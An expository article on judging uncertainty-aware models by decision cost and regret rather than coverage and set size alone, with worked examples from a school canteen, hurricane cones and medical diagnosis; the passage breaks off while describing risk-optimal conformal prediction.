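# Evaluating uncertainty-aware models by decision cost and regret

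## Prediction sets, coverage, decision cost and regret

Evaluating by decision cost and regret means judging predictive models by the decisions people make with them. It applies mainly to uncertainty-aware models, which give a range of possible outcomes, or a probability for each, instead of one best guess. Researchers usually grade such a model on how often the truth falls inside the range and how narrow the range is, but neither measure takes decisions into account. A cost-based evaluation directly measures the losses that result from decisions, such as the money a canteen manager loses to waste and shortage when buying food based on a demand forecast. The subject draws on statistics to produce the ranges and on operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, to decide how to act on them.

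### What an uncertainty-aware model outputs

A prediction set contains the outcomes that a model marks as plausible for one case. When the outcome is one number, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, the set may be an interval, such as 18 to 24 degrees. When the outcome is a category, the set may be a list of labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of a fox squirrel, where the list of candidate classes grows as the picture gets harder to classify. When the outcome is several numbers, the set may be a region of the plane or of a higher-dimensional space. A full probability distribution contains more information than a prediction set, and one can derive a set from it by keeping, say, the middle 90% of the probability.

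The cone on American hurricane maps is a familiar prediction set. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position of the storm's center, sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from a five-year sample. The cone is the area these circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 nautical miles five days ahead. The NHC's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, which it is testing the same season, replaces the circles with ellipses around the same forecast positions, because the typical error along a storm's track can differ from the typical error across it.

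Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the prediction set. The target coverage is usually written as 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user will tolerate. For each hurricane circle, 1 − α is two-thirds.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The hurricane method uses past errors to draw a set large enough to hold most of them. Split conformal prediction does much the same, but adds a small correction that provides a coverage guarantee, and it works with any predictive model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces an early form of conformal prediction to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and the split version to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The procedure has four steps.

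1. Fit a model f on one part of the data.
2. Take n further cases that the model has not seen, the calibration set, and give each a score that grows with the disagreement between prediction and truth. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where x stands for what the model knows about the case and y for the true outcome.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.
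4. For a new case, let the prediction set C(x) hold every outcome whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

For example, a school canteen might use a model to forecast how many pupils will want lunch. On ten held-out days, the forecast missed by 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 21 lunches. The manager wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2 and the position in this sorted list is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth-smallest error is 15, so if the forecast for tomorrow is 100 lunches, the prediction set runs from 85 to 115.

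The formula uses n + 1 because it counts tomorrow's error along with the n calibration errors. Here there are ten calibration errors, so tomorrow's is the eleventh. If tomorrow is a day of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. The eighth calibration error, 12, bounds 80% of the ten. Ignoring ties, though, tomorrow's error stays within it with probability 8/11, or 73%, which is short of the 80% target. It stays within the ninth with probability 9/11, or 82%.

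A small calibration set also limits the coverage a useful prediction set can guarantee. At a target of 95%, the canteen's position would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but the canteen has only ten errors. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) follows the usual convention of treating the missing value as infinite. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome, which makes it valid but useless. Avoiding this at a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases.

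The score in step 2 determines the shape of the set. Absolute error gives intervals of the same width every day. Dividing that error by an estimate of how noisy each day is gives wider intervals on the harder days. For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. With two outcomes at once, different scores produce discs, boxes, ellipses or polygons. The coverage guarantee holds for all of these scores, and even for an uninformative one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of the possible labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

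### Coverage holds on average over cases

In symbols, the guarantee for a new case is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Ten calibration days in June and a new day in January probably aren't, because appetites and attendance change with the season.

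The probability in the formula is called marginal coverage because it is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. It does not guarantee coverage for any particular kind of case. Suppose the canteen's interval contains the truth on 90% of days from Monday to Thursday but on only 40% of Fridays, when pupils leave early in unpredictable numbers. Fridays are one school day in five, so overall coverage is exactly 80% and the guarantee holds, though the interval is close to worthless on Fridays. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage as "right on average, but not necessarily for each individual".

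The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give lower coverage. If the ten calibration days were unusually calm, q would be too small and every later interval would be too narrow. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the exact distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets when cases are independent and there are no ties. It is a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve on the range from 0 to 1. For the canteen, it has a mean of 82% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and there is about a 15% chance that the manager's interval will cover fewer than 70% of future days. With a thousand calibration days, the standard deviation shrinks to about 1.3 points.

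Anyone can reach full coverage by drawing an enormous set, so researchers report size next to it. Set volume is the width of an interval, the area of a region in the plane, or the number of labels in a list. On m test cases an evaluator computes

coverage = (number of cases with yᵢ inside C(xᵢ)) / m

average volume = (1/m) × Σ vol(C(xᵢ)).

The canteen's interval has a volume of 30 lunches.

### From a prediction set to a decision

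Now let the manager act. Write z for the action, here the number of lunches to cook, and c(z, y) for the decision cost: what action z costs once the true outcome y is known. Say that each lunch cooked costs $2, each leftover costs another $3 to dispose of, and each pupil who finds the counter empty gets a bought-in meal at $6. Then

c(z, y) = 2z + 3 × max(z − y, 0) + 6 × max(y − z, 0).

The hindsight optimum z\*(y) is the action that would have cost least had the manager known y in advance. In the canteen that means cooking exactly as many lunches as there are pupils, at $2 each. Regret is the difference between the two costs:

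regret(z, y) = c(z, y) − c(z\*(y), y).

Regret is never negative. If the manager cooks 105 lunches and 95 pupils come, the decision cost is $240. The hindsight optimum would have cost $190, so the regret is $50. Regret excludes the $190 because feeding 95 pupils would have cost that much anyway.

Both quantities require the true outcome. Worst-case cost does not, because it depends only on the action and the prediction set:

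worst-case cost(z, x) = max over u in C(x) of c(z, u).

Here u runs through every outcome in the set. Robust optimization, the branch of operations research that plans against bad outcomes, chooses the action for which this number is lowest:

robust decision(x) = the z that attains min over z of max over u in C(x) of c(z, u).

The formula first computes each action's highest cost over the outcomes in the set, then selects the action for which that cost is lowest. In this literature, the prediction set is called the "uncertainty set".

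The canteen's worst-case cost occurs at one of the two ends of the interval. If only 85 pupils come, the cost is 2z + 3(z − 85), which rises with each extra lunch cooked, while if 115 come, it is 2z + 6(115 − z), which falls. Both costs equal $270 at z = 105, so the robust decision is to cook 105 lunches. The table compares this decision with cooking the point forecast and cooking for the top of the interval, with regret in parentheses.

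| Lunches cooked | Worst-case cost over 85–115 | Cost if 95 pupils come | Cost if 112 pupils come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $290 | $215 ($25) | $272 ($48) |
| 105 | $270 | $240 ($50) | $252 ($28) |
| 115 | $320 | $290 ($100) | $239 ($15) |

The robust decision is not the cheapest of the three on either day, but it keeps the bill to at most $270 as long as the true number lies between 85 and 115. If the set contains the true number at least 80% of the time on average, then at least 80% of the time the realized cost stays at or below the worst-case cost computed the evening before. That limit does not apply when the true number falls outside the set, and a day with 125 pupils would cost $330. Min-max is one way to act on a prediction set. Another, used in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026), is to minimize expected loss under the worst probability distributions consistent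 with the coverage.

### Conformal sets in robust optimization

Robust optimization protects a decision against the outcomes in an uncertainty set around the forecast, but a point forecast doesn't indicate how large that set should be, as Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) observe in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*. Planners could choose the size by hand, according to how cautious they want to be, or derive it by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, proposed using split conformal prediction instead. They scored errors with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center after allowing for the spread and correlation of the data, so the prediction set is an ellipse.

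Johnstone and Cox give an example that divides one unit of budget between two options whose costs are uncertain and correlated. Over an elliptical uncertainty set, an even split has a worst-case cost of 1.73, while putting 10% in one option and 90% in the other raises it to about 1.91. They then simulated the problem with 2 and with 10 options, between 100 and 2,500 past observations, and normal and heavier-tailed costs, repeating each experiment 100 times. The conformal ellipses came much closer to their target coverage than ellipses built by assuming a normal distribution.

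The conformal sets did not lead to better decisions. They did about as well as the normal-based sets when judged by the high end of realized costs on test data. Optimizing without an uncertainty set did better than either in two of the three cost scenarios. Johnstone and Cox thought the comparison might be unfair, since the normal-based sets had missed their coverage target, and they called for more work on the poor performance of robust optimization. If they had not measured decision costs, their paper would have reported a plain success for the conformal sets.

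Much of the later work on prediction sets doesn't measure the cost of acting on them. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) calls coverage the "central criterion" and adds set size as the measure of practical usefulness. In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call coverage and volume the "two commonly used metrics". They add a third, the number of separate convex pieces in a set, partly because a robust optimizer has to search every piece. Like the other two, this metric describes the set but not the cost of acting on it.

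Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, would leave coverage out of comparisons between score functions. If the implementation is correct and the calibration set is reasonably large, coverage differs from 1 − α only by chance, so it cannot be used to rank score functions. They would then be ranked by set size, although a smaller set can lead to a worse decision. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, measured worst-case cost and regret on a public dataset of heating and cooling loads in buildings. They write that earlier evaluations on the same data had reported only coverage and set volume.

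## Why coverage and set size do not show which model leads to better decisions

The smaller of two equally reliable sets is not always more useful, although researchers assume it is when they rank models first by coverage and then by set size. A very wide set is of little use, such as a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees, but making a set smaller does not always make it more useful. A counterexample with two possible actions and five possible outcomes can be worked out by hand.

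### A smaller set that leads to a worse choice

A firm must choose one of two plans for the same job. A model forecasts that plan 1 will cost $10,000 and plan 2 will cost $12,000. The forecast is exactly right 80% of the time. Otherwise, it is wrong about the cost of one of the two plans, in one of four equally likely ways.

| True cost of plan 1 | True cost of plan 2 | Probability | Inside set A? | Inside set B? |
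|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 80% | yes | yes |
| 13 | 12 | 5% | yes | no |
| 7 | 12 | 5% | yes | no |
| 10 | 13 | 5% | no | yes |
| 10 | 11 | 5% | no | yes |

Set A contains every pair of costs within 4 of the forecast for plan 1 and within 0.5 of the forecast for plan 2, so its area is 8 × 1 = 8. Set B contains every pair within 1.5 of both forecasts, so its area is 3 × 3 = 9. Both sets contain the true costs 90% of the time. Set A is better by the usual standard because it has the same coverage and a smaller area.

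Now let the firm make the robust decision, which is to pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over the set.

| | Using set A | Using set B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost of plan 1 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Worst-case cost of plan 2 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Robust decision | plan 2 | plan 1 |
| Average cost of that decision | 12 | 10 |
| Average regret | 2.05 | 0.05 |

With the smaller set, the firm pays 20% more on average and gets no extra protection in return, since neither plan ever costs more than 13. Plan 1 costs more than plan 2 in only 5% of cases, when plan 1 costs 13 and plan 2 costs 12.

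Set A can lead to the better decision when the firm has different options. Suppose plan 1 is unavailable, and the firm must choose between plan 2 and a contractor who charges a fixed 12.8. Using set A, the firm sees that plan 2 costs at most 12.5, so it chooses plan 2 and pays 12 on average. Using set B, it sees that plan 2 could cost 13.5, so it hires the contractor and pays 12.8. The sets and their coverage are the same as before, so no measure computed from the sets alone could rank them correctly for both choices.

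Two different sets often lead to the same decision. If the forecast for plan 2 were 15, with the same errors around it, the firm would choose plan 1 with either set.

### Volume ignores direction

The reason is easiest to see when the cost is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the uncertain quantities. Write ŷ for the forecast, e for a possible error, E for the errors that the set allows for, and z for the weights that an action puts on each quantity. Choosing plan 1 means z = (1, 0). Then

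worst-case cost = z·ŷ + max over e in E of z·e.

The last term, called the support function of E, is how far the set extends in the direction z. Nothing else about the set affects the worst-case cost of that action. For a rectangle that extends r₁ and r₂ to either side of the forecast, the extra cost is z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ when the weights are not negative, while the area is 4r₁r₂. Doubling r₁ and halving r₂ leaves the area the same but doubles the extra cost for plan 1. Set A has a small area because it is very thin in the direction of plan 2, but the firm rejects plan 1 because the set is long in the direction of plan 1.

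The same holds for ellipses. If a matrix Σ describes the spread of the errors and r is the radius of the ellipse, the extra cost is r√(zᵀΣz), while the volume in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ√det(Σ). The determinant multiplies the spreads along all the axes, so it does not depend on which axis points toward higher costs. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three sets that each cover 85% of the same points. The set turned away from the high-loss directions has a lower worst-case loss than the two standard shapes.

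The diameter of the set, which is the greatest distance between any two of its points, does limit regret. Suppose the truth lies in the set and a one-unit change in the outcome changes the cost of any action by at most L. The robust decision minimizes worst-case cost over the set, so its actual cost is at most the worst-case cost of the hindsight optimum. That worst-case cost exceeds the hindsight optimum's actual cost by at most L times the diameter, so regret is also at most L times the diameter.

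If the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in cost for the two plans, L is 1 and the diameters of sets A and B are 8 and 3. When the true costs are in the set, regret is then at most 8 with set A and 3 with set B. Area gives no such limit, because a long, thin set can have almost no area and still have a large diameter. But diameter is a poor way to rank sets, because it also ranks set B first in the contractor example, where set A led to the cheaper choice.

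Zhao and colleagues note that an earlier bound of this kind used the diameter. They derive a bound that separates the scale of the forecast errors from how sensitive the decision is to them. They write that coverage alone "does not quantify the efficiency cost of robustness".

Many methods nevertheless choose a set's shape to minimize its volume. In *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) look for the center μ and matrix M that minimize the volume of the region ‖M(y − μ)‖ ≤ 1 while keeping a 1 − α share of the data points inside it. For a fixed norm, the volume is proportional to 1/det(M), so they minimize −log det(M). They can also fit the norm ‖·‖ to the data, which can change the region from an ellipse to something closer to a diamond or a box. A separate calibration set then restores the coverage guarantee.

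The resulting sets can describe the errors very well, but the calculation doesn't use a cost function, and swapping the long and short axes wouldn't change the determinant. Yang and colleagues use the same standard when they define an optimal set as the one with the least volume at the required coverage.

Set size is a reliable guide to worst-case cost when one set lies entirely inside the other, because no action can then have a higher worst-case cost over the inner set than over the outer one. For example, a canteen manager who replaces an interval of 85 to 115 lunches with one of 90 to 110, at the same coverage, lowers the worst-case cost of every action. This argument doesn't apply to sets A and B, which overlap without either containing the other.

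### When a longer list of labels is more useful

In classification, a smaller prediction set can be harder to act on than a larger one, because some labels call for the same action and others don't. A doctor can act at once on a set containing eczema, contact dermatitis and psoriasis, because steroid creams are a common treatment for all three. A set containing only eczema and melanoma is smaller, but the doctor still has to choose between a cream and surgery.

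In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) built prediction sets that take the cost of the set into account. One standard conformal method adds labels from the most to the least probable until it reaches a calibrated threshold. Their greedy method changes the order by weighing, at each step, a label's probability against the cost of the set with that label included, so labels from a disease family already in the set tend to come earlier. Calibration works as usual, and the coverage guarantee still holds. In one of their examples, the patient had squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The standard set held nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, while theirs held five, all malignant.

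They tested the methods on the Fitzpatrick collection of clinical photographs, which covers 114 skin conditions. The task is hard, and their classifier identified the right condition only 37% of the time. They chose a target coverage of 90% and defined the cost of a prediction set as the number of disease families it included. They also tried a penalized method, which keeps the usual order of labels but adds a cost term to the conformal score.

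| Method | Average labels per set | Average disease families per set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 41.8 | 6.13 |
| Penalized | 34.7 | 5.56 |
| Greedy | 64.2 | 2.94 |

The greedy sets are about 50% larger than the standard ones but involve fewer than half as many disease families, so the greedy method ranks last by set size and first by number of families. Still, 64 labels is more than half of all the conditions in the data, so a set that large helps only a doctor who can act on the disease family. The cost here also depends only on the set, and Cortes-Gomez and colleagues didn't measure what doctors did with the sets or what happened to patients.

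A method can sometimes make sets both smaller and more useful. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, the penalized method cut the average set size from 17.1 labels to 1.2 and the average number of categories from 6.07 to 1.07.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) comes closer to measuring decision quality because it assigns costs to errors. Its benchmark covers 15 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, where "yes" is rare. A missed "yes" costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. When the prediction set does not contain exactly one label, the case goes to a human reviewer, at a cost between 0.1 and 5.

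With a coverage target of 90%, standard conformal sets covered only 30.5% of the rare cases, which are the expensive ones to miss. Calibrating each class separately raised that to 92.2%, and a version that also controls for cost reached 97.7%. The sets grew with each step, and the reported cost per case fell. The last two columns of the table below add the cost of reviewers at the lowest and highest price.

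| Method | Average set size | Share needing review | Reported cost | Cost with reviews at 0.1 | Cost with reviews at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 1.04 | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| Calibrated by class | 1.36 | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.18 | 2.06 |
| Calibrated by class, with cost control | 1.71 | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.09 | 3.62 |

The reported costs appear to exclude the cost of reviewers. Even at the lowest price, reviewing 71.9% of cases would add 0.072 per case, which is more than the entire reported cost of 0.021. With reviews included, the largest sets have the lowest total cost when the review price is low and the highest when it is high. At a price of 5 per review, the firm or hospital would do better without prediction sets, because a simple probability threshold tuned to the error costs came to 0.34 per case with no reviews.

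### Joining width and misses in one score

Coverage counts every miss equally. If the canteen's interval is 85 to 115, it misses once whether 116 pupils come or 160. The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, also takes account of how far off the interval was. For an interval from a to b and a true outcome y,

interval score = (b − a) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y falls inside, and lower scores are better. At the canteen α is 0.2, so each lunch outside the interval adds 10 points. The score is 30 if 95 pupils come, 40 if 116 come and 480 if 160 come.

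Scores that combine width and coverage directly can reward useless intervals. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call this the Casella paradox. Suppose a score adds up the width and subtracts 20 points for each hit, so that lower is better. With 80% coverage, the canteen's interval averages 30 − 16 = 14. A single-number "interval" has no width and hardly ever hits, so it averages about 0, which is a better score. The interval score avoids this because its penalty for a miss grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval. On the canteen's ten calibration days, the point forecast missed by 8.7 lunches on average and would score 87, while the interval would score 36.

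Askanazi and colleagues also found a justification for the usual practice of requiring correct coverage and then preferring the shortest interval. It comes from a game between a forecaster and an adversary who can impose an unlimited penalty for coverage below the target. The forecaster's best reply is the shortest interval with exactly the right coverage. But every model that falls short gets an infinitely bad score, so the game cannot rank two models that both fall short, even narrowly.

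A good score should also be lowest, on average, for a forecaster who honestly reports the interval they believe in. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for practically relevant classes of distributions, no score has this property for the shortest interval. The interval score has it for the equal-tailed interval, which leaves a probability of α/2 on each side. They note that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used versions of the interval score.

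The interval score improves on coverage and width, but it reflects the costs of one particular user. With α = 0.2, the upper end of the best interval is the right capacity for someone who pays 1 for each unit of capacity and 10 for each unit of shortage. For the canteen manager, each surplus lunch costs $5, including disposal, and each missing lunch costs a net $4 ($6 for a replacement minus $2 saved on cooking). The manager therefore minimizes average cost by cooking the 44th percentile of demand, since 4/(4 + 5) ≈ 0.44. The interval score depends only on the two ends of the interval, so two models can have identical scores but give the manager different 44th percentiles.

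Even intervals with equal scores can lead to different actions. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At α = 0.2, the interval from 1 to 2 and the interval from 0 to 3 both have an expected score of 3. The first is narrower but misses the outcome more often. If the outcome were demand for a spare part, a shop that stocked enough to cover the top of the interval would hold two parts with the first interval and three with the second.

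Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters would do better to report full probability distributions, which one can compare with established measures such as log-likelihood.

### The case for coverage

An evaluator can measure coverage from forecasts and outcomes alone, without knowing anyone's costs. This is useful when a forecast has many kinds of users. Ship captains, mayors and families all look at the hurricane cone, for example, and no single cost function describes them all. An evaluator can still check how often storms stayed inside the circles that make up the cone, without deciding what a delayed evacuation costs.

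Such a count can reveal, without a cost function, failures that matter to almost every user. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) examines equations that language models proposed to fit scientific data. Several equations can fit the same observations but diverge outside the observed range. Standard conformal intervals around the chosen equation reached their 90% target within that range but frequently failed beyond it.

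Coverage also gives every other user a limit on cost like the canteen manager's, whatever their cost function. One set with 90% coverage gives the ship captain and the mayor each a limit that holds at least 90% of the time, even though their limits and actions differ.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that for one kind of decision maker nothing works better than a well-chosen prediction set. This person wants a guarantee that holds with high probability. Kiyani and colleagues write it in terms of utility, but in terms of cost the person looks for an action rule a(x) and a limit v(x) such that

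P(c(a(X), Y) ≤ v(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the limit as low as possible on average. Financial analysts know this kind of quantity as value at risk. The theorem shows that one can always get the best rule and limit by making the robust decision over some prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α.

For any rule and limit that satisfy the guarantee, let the prediction set in each case contain every outcome for which the chosen action costs no more than the limit. The guarantee implies that this set has the required coverage, and the robust decision over it has a worst-case cost no higher than the limit. So the decision maker loses nothing by working with prediction sets. Kiyani and colleagues also considered a person who knows only the set and its coverage. If α is below one half, the robust decision gives that person the best guarantee against the least favorable distribution.

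This is a strong argument for coverage, but not for small volume. In the two-plan example, plan 1 costs at most 10 with a probability of 95%, and no limit below 10 would hold 90% of the time for either plan. The matching set has infinite area, because it contains every pair of costs in which plan 1 costs at most 10, whatever plan 2 costs. Yet with this set the firm chooses plan 1 with a limit of 10, which is lower than the limits of 11.5 from set B and 12.5 from set A.

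Kiyani and colleagues point out that in classification, the sets with the fewest labels on average contain every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, but the best sets for a risk-averse decision maker need not have that form. Their method designs sets for a given utility function. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, it achieved higher utility at every risk level than several other conformal methods, including that of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues.

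Kiyani and colleagues write that for people who want the lowest average cost, the right input is a calibrated probability for each outcome, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a person can do with a prediction set instead. In its example, a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely receives a set of possible diagnoses that does not show which is the most likely.

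Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible conditions whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose a set with 95% coverage contains only the second and third. A doctor who rescales the prior probabilities within the set would give the second condition a probability of 63%, while a doctor who treats everything in the set as equally likely would give it 50%. If treatment for the second condition is worthwhile only above 60%, the two doctors act differently on the same set. The correct probability depends on how often each condition is the true one when the model produces this set, which the coverage rate doesn't show. They conclude that no single rule for using a prediction set is best when the aim is the lowest average cost.

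The doctor may also have information that the model was not given, such as what the patient said on the phone. Coverage is an average over all patients, so it could be much lower among those who said something worrying.

Coverage can fail to support a cost limit when the action changes the outcome. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to predict what would happen under each. Suppose each drug's prediction set covers the patient's response 90% of the time, and a set that misses is always too optimistic. When only one set misses, a doctor who picks the drug with the more promising set will tend to pick that drug. If the two sets never miss for the same patient, the chosen drug's set could miss up to 20% of the time. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore replaces coverage for each action with coverage for the action the person actually takes. One can check this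 only after specifying how the person chooses.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could reverse their usual priorities by first requiring a minimum level of utility and then making coverage as high as possible. To do that, an evaluator has to start by specifying the decision and the loss from each outcome.

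## Specifying the decision and the rule that turns a prediction into an action

To compare models by decision cost, an evaluator first writes down the available actions, the possible outcomes, the cost of each combination, and who bears that cost. The evaluator then chooses a decision rule and uses it for every model.

### Actions, outcomes and costs

A table is enough when there are only a few actions and outcomes. In the one below, from Wang and Dobriban's *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and chooses one of four actions. The costs are relative and have no unit.

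| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Every row contains a zero because each condition has one ideal response, so cost and regret are the same here.

The numbers in such a table are judgments, and changing them can change the decision. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of being normal, 4% of pneumonia, 4% of COVID-19 and 2% of lung opacity. The expected cost is 0.98 for no action and 5.6 for more tests, so the doctor does nothing. Wang and Dobriban also use a second table, in which a sick patient who gets no treatment or the wrong one costs ten times as much. For the same forecast, this table raises the expected cost of no action to 9.8. The expected cost of more tests is still 5.6, so more tests become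 the best choice.

Who bears each cost matters because people tend to choose what is cheapest for them. In the canteen example, if an outside caterer pays for cooking and disposal while the school pays for the bought-in meals, the caterer's cheapest plan is to cook nothing, whatever the forecast. Similarly, an unnecessary quarantine mostly harms the patient, while a missed COVID-19 case also harms the people the patient infects. A table that counted only the hospital's expenses would leave out much of these harms.

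If the decision rule differs between models, the evaluator can't tell whether a lower decision cost came from the model or the rule. Using the same rule is harder when one model supplies probabilities and another supplies only prediction sets. The evaluator can derive sets from the first model's probabilities and apply a set-based rule to both. This discards some of the information in the probabilities, so it helps to also report the first model's decision cost when its probabilities are used directly.

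### Four decision rules

Four common rules can disagree even about a simple case. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is either healthy or ill. Not treating costs 0 if the patient is healthy and 100 if ill, while treating always costs 3. The model predicts a 2% chance of illness, and its prediction set at α = 5% contains only "healthy".

Under the **lowest expected cost** rule, the doctor multiplies each action's possible costs by their probabilities, adds them up, and picks the action with the lowest total. Not treating has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than the cost of treating, 3, so the doctor does not treat. This rule needs a calibrated probability for each outcome. If the true chance of illness were 4%, not treating would have an expected cost of 4, and the doctor would be making the wrong choice. The rule suits people who, like the canteen manager,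 make many similar decisions and can tolerate bad days because good ones offset them.

**Lowest tail cost.** Some people care mainly about their worst days. A small firm may accept a higher average cost to avoid a loss that could bankrupt it. Conditional value at risk measures the average cost in the worst share β of cases:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/β) × E[max(cost − t, 0)] }.

The best t is the value at risk, a cost that the person exceeds with probability at most β. With β = 5%, the worst 5% of cases among untreated patients are the 2% who are ill, at a cost of 100 each, and 3% who are healthy, at a cost of 0. Their average cost is (2 × 100 + 3 × 0)/5 = 40, far more than the 3 for treating, so the doctor treats. The value at risk of not treating is 0, because fewer than 5% of patients are ill, so a doctor who used that measure would ignore the illness.

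Setting β to 100% gives the expected cost, and smaller values put more weight on the worst outcomes. The rule needs accurate probabilities for rare, high-cost outcomes. These probabilities are the hardest to check because the data contain few such outcomes.

**The robust decision** is the action with the lowest worst-case cost over the outcomes in the prediction set, and it needs only that set. "Healthy" is the only outcome in the set here, so the doctor compares a cost of 0 for not treating with 3 for treating, and does not treat. Kiyani and colleagues proved this rule optimal for someone who wants a cost limit that holds with high probability. The rule ignores outcomes outside the set, so the doctor would still not treat if an untreated illness cost 100,000.

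**Lowest worst case with a penalty.** *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a penalty for outcomes outside the set. For each action, let "in" be the highest cost over outcomes in the set and "out" the highest cost over outcomes outside it. The doctor picks the action with the lowest value of

in + α × max(out − in, 0).

The formula comes from a game against an adversary who may choose any probabilities that give the set at least 1 − α. If the worst outcome outside the set costs more than the worst one inside, the adversary puts probability α on the outside outcome and 1 − α on the inside one. The expected cost is then (1 − α) × in + α × out, which equals the formula above. Otherwise, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst outcome inside, and the penalty is zero.

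The formula gives 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the untreated patient and 3 for the treated patient, so the doctor treats.

| Rule | What it needs from the model | Not treating | Treating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Probabilities | 2 | 3 | Do not treat |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | Probabilities, accurate in the tail | 40 | 3 | Treat |
| Worst case in the set | Prediction set | 0 | 3 | Do not treat |
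| Worst case with a penalty | Prediction set and α | 5 | 3 | Treat |

If the 2% forecast is right, a doctor who follows the penalized rule has an average loss that is 1 higher than necessary. But someone who sees only the set cannot tell whether the chance of illness is 2% or 5%.

The penalized rule also requires the highest possible cost outside the set, which can take some thought to determine when the outcome is a number. Suppose the canteen never serves fewer than 60 or more than 150 pupils. With the interval from 85 to 115 and α = 20%, cooking 105 lunches has a worst-case cost of $270 inside the interval and $480 outside it, so the formula gives 270 + 0.2 × (480 − 270) = $312. No other number of lunches gives a lower result, so the manager cooks 105 under either set-based rule. The penalty changes the decision only when outcomes outside the set are expensive enough compared with those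 inside it.

### What the penalty assumes about coverage

The penalized rule assumes that, for each patient, the set has at least a 95% probability of containing the true condition, given all the information available to the model. Split conformal prediction guarantees 95% coverage only on average over patients.

The difference can be large. Suppose 20 patients in 100 get the set "healthy" and the other 80 get a set with both labels, which always contains the true one. Coverage of 95% allows five misses, all of which must be among the 20. One in four of those patients is then ill, so leaving them untreated costs 25 per patient on average, while the penalized rule assumes at most 5. If treatment costs 3, the doctor still correctly treats them. If it costs 10, the doctor wrongly leaves all 20 untreated, because 5 is less than 10.

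Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that coverage for each case is generally impossible to guarantee when the model's inputs are continuous. They assume this stronger form of coverage to derive the rule, then test the rule on sets with only average coverage.

### Risk-optimal conformal prediction

Wang and Dobriban also designed a method, risk-optimal conformal prediction, that builds prediction sets to go with their rule. For a given case and coverage level t, it works as follows.

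1. For each action, use the model's probabilities to find Q, the lowest limit that the action's cost stays within with probability t.
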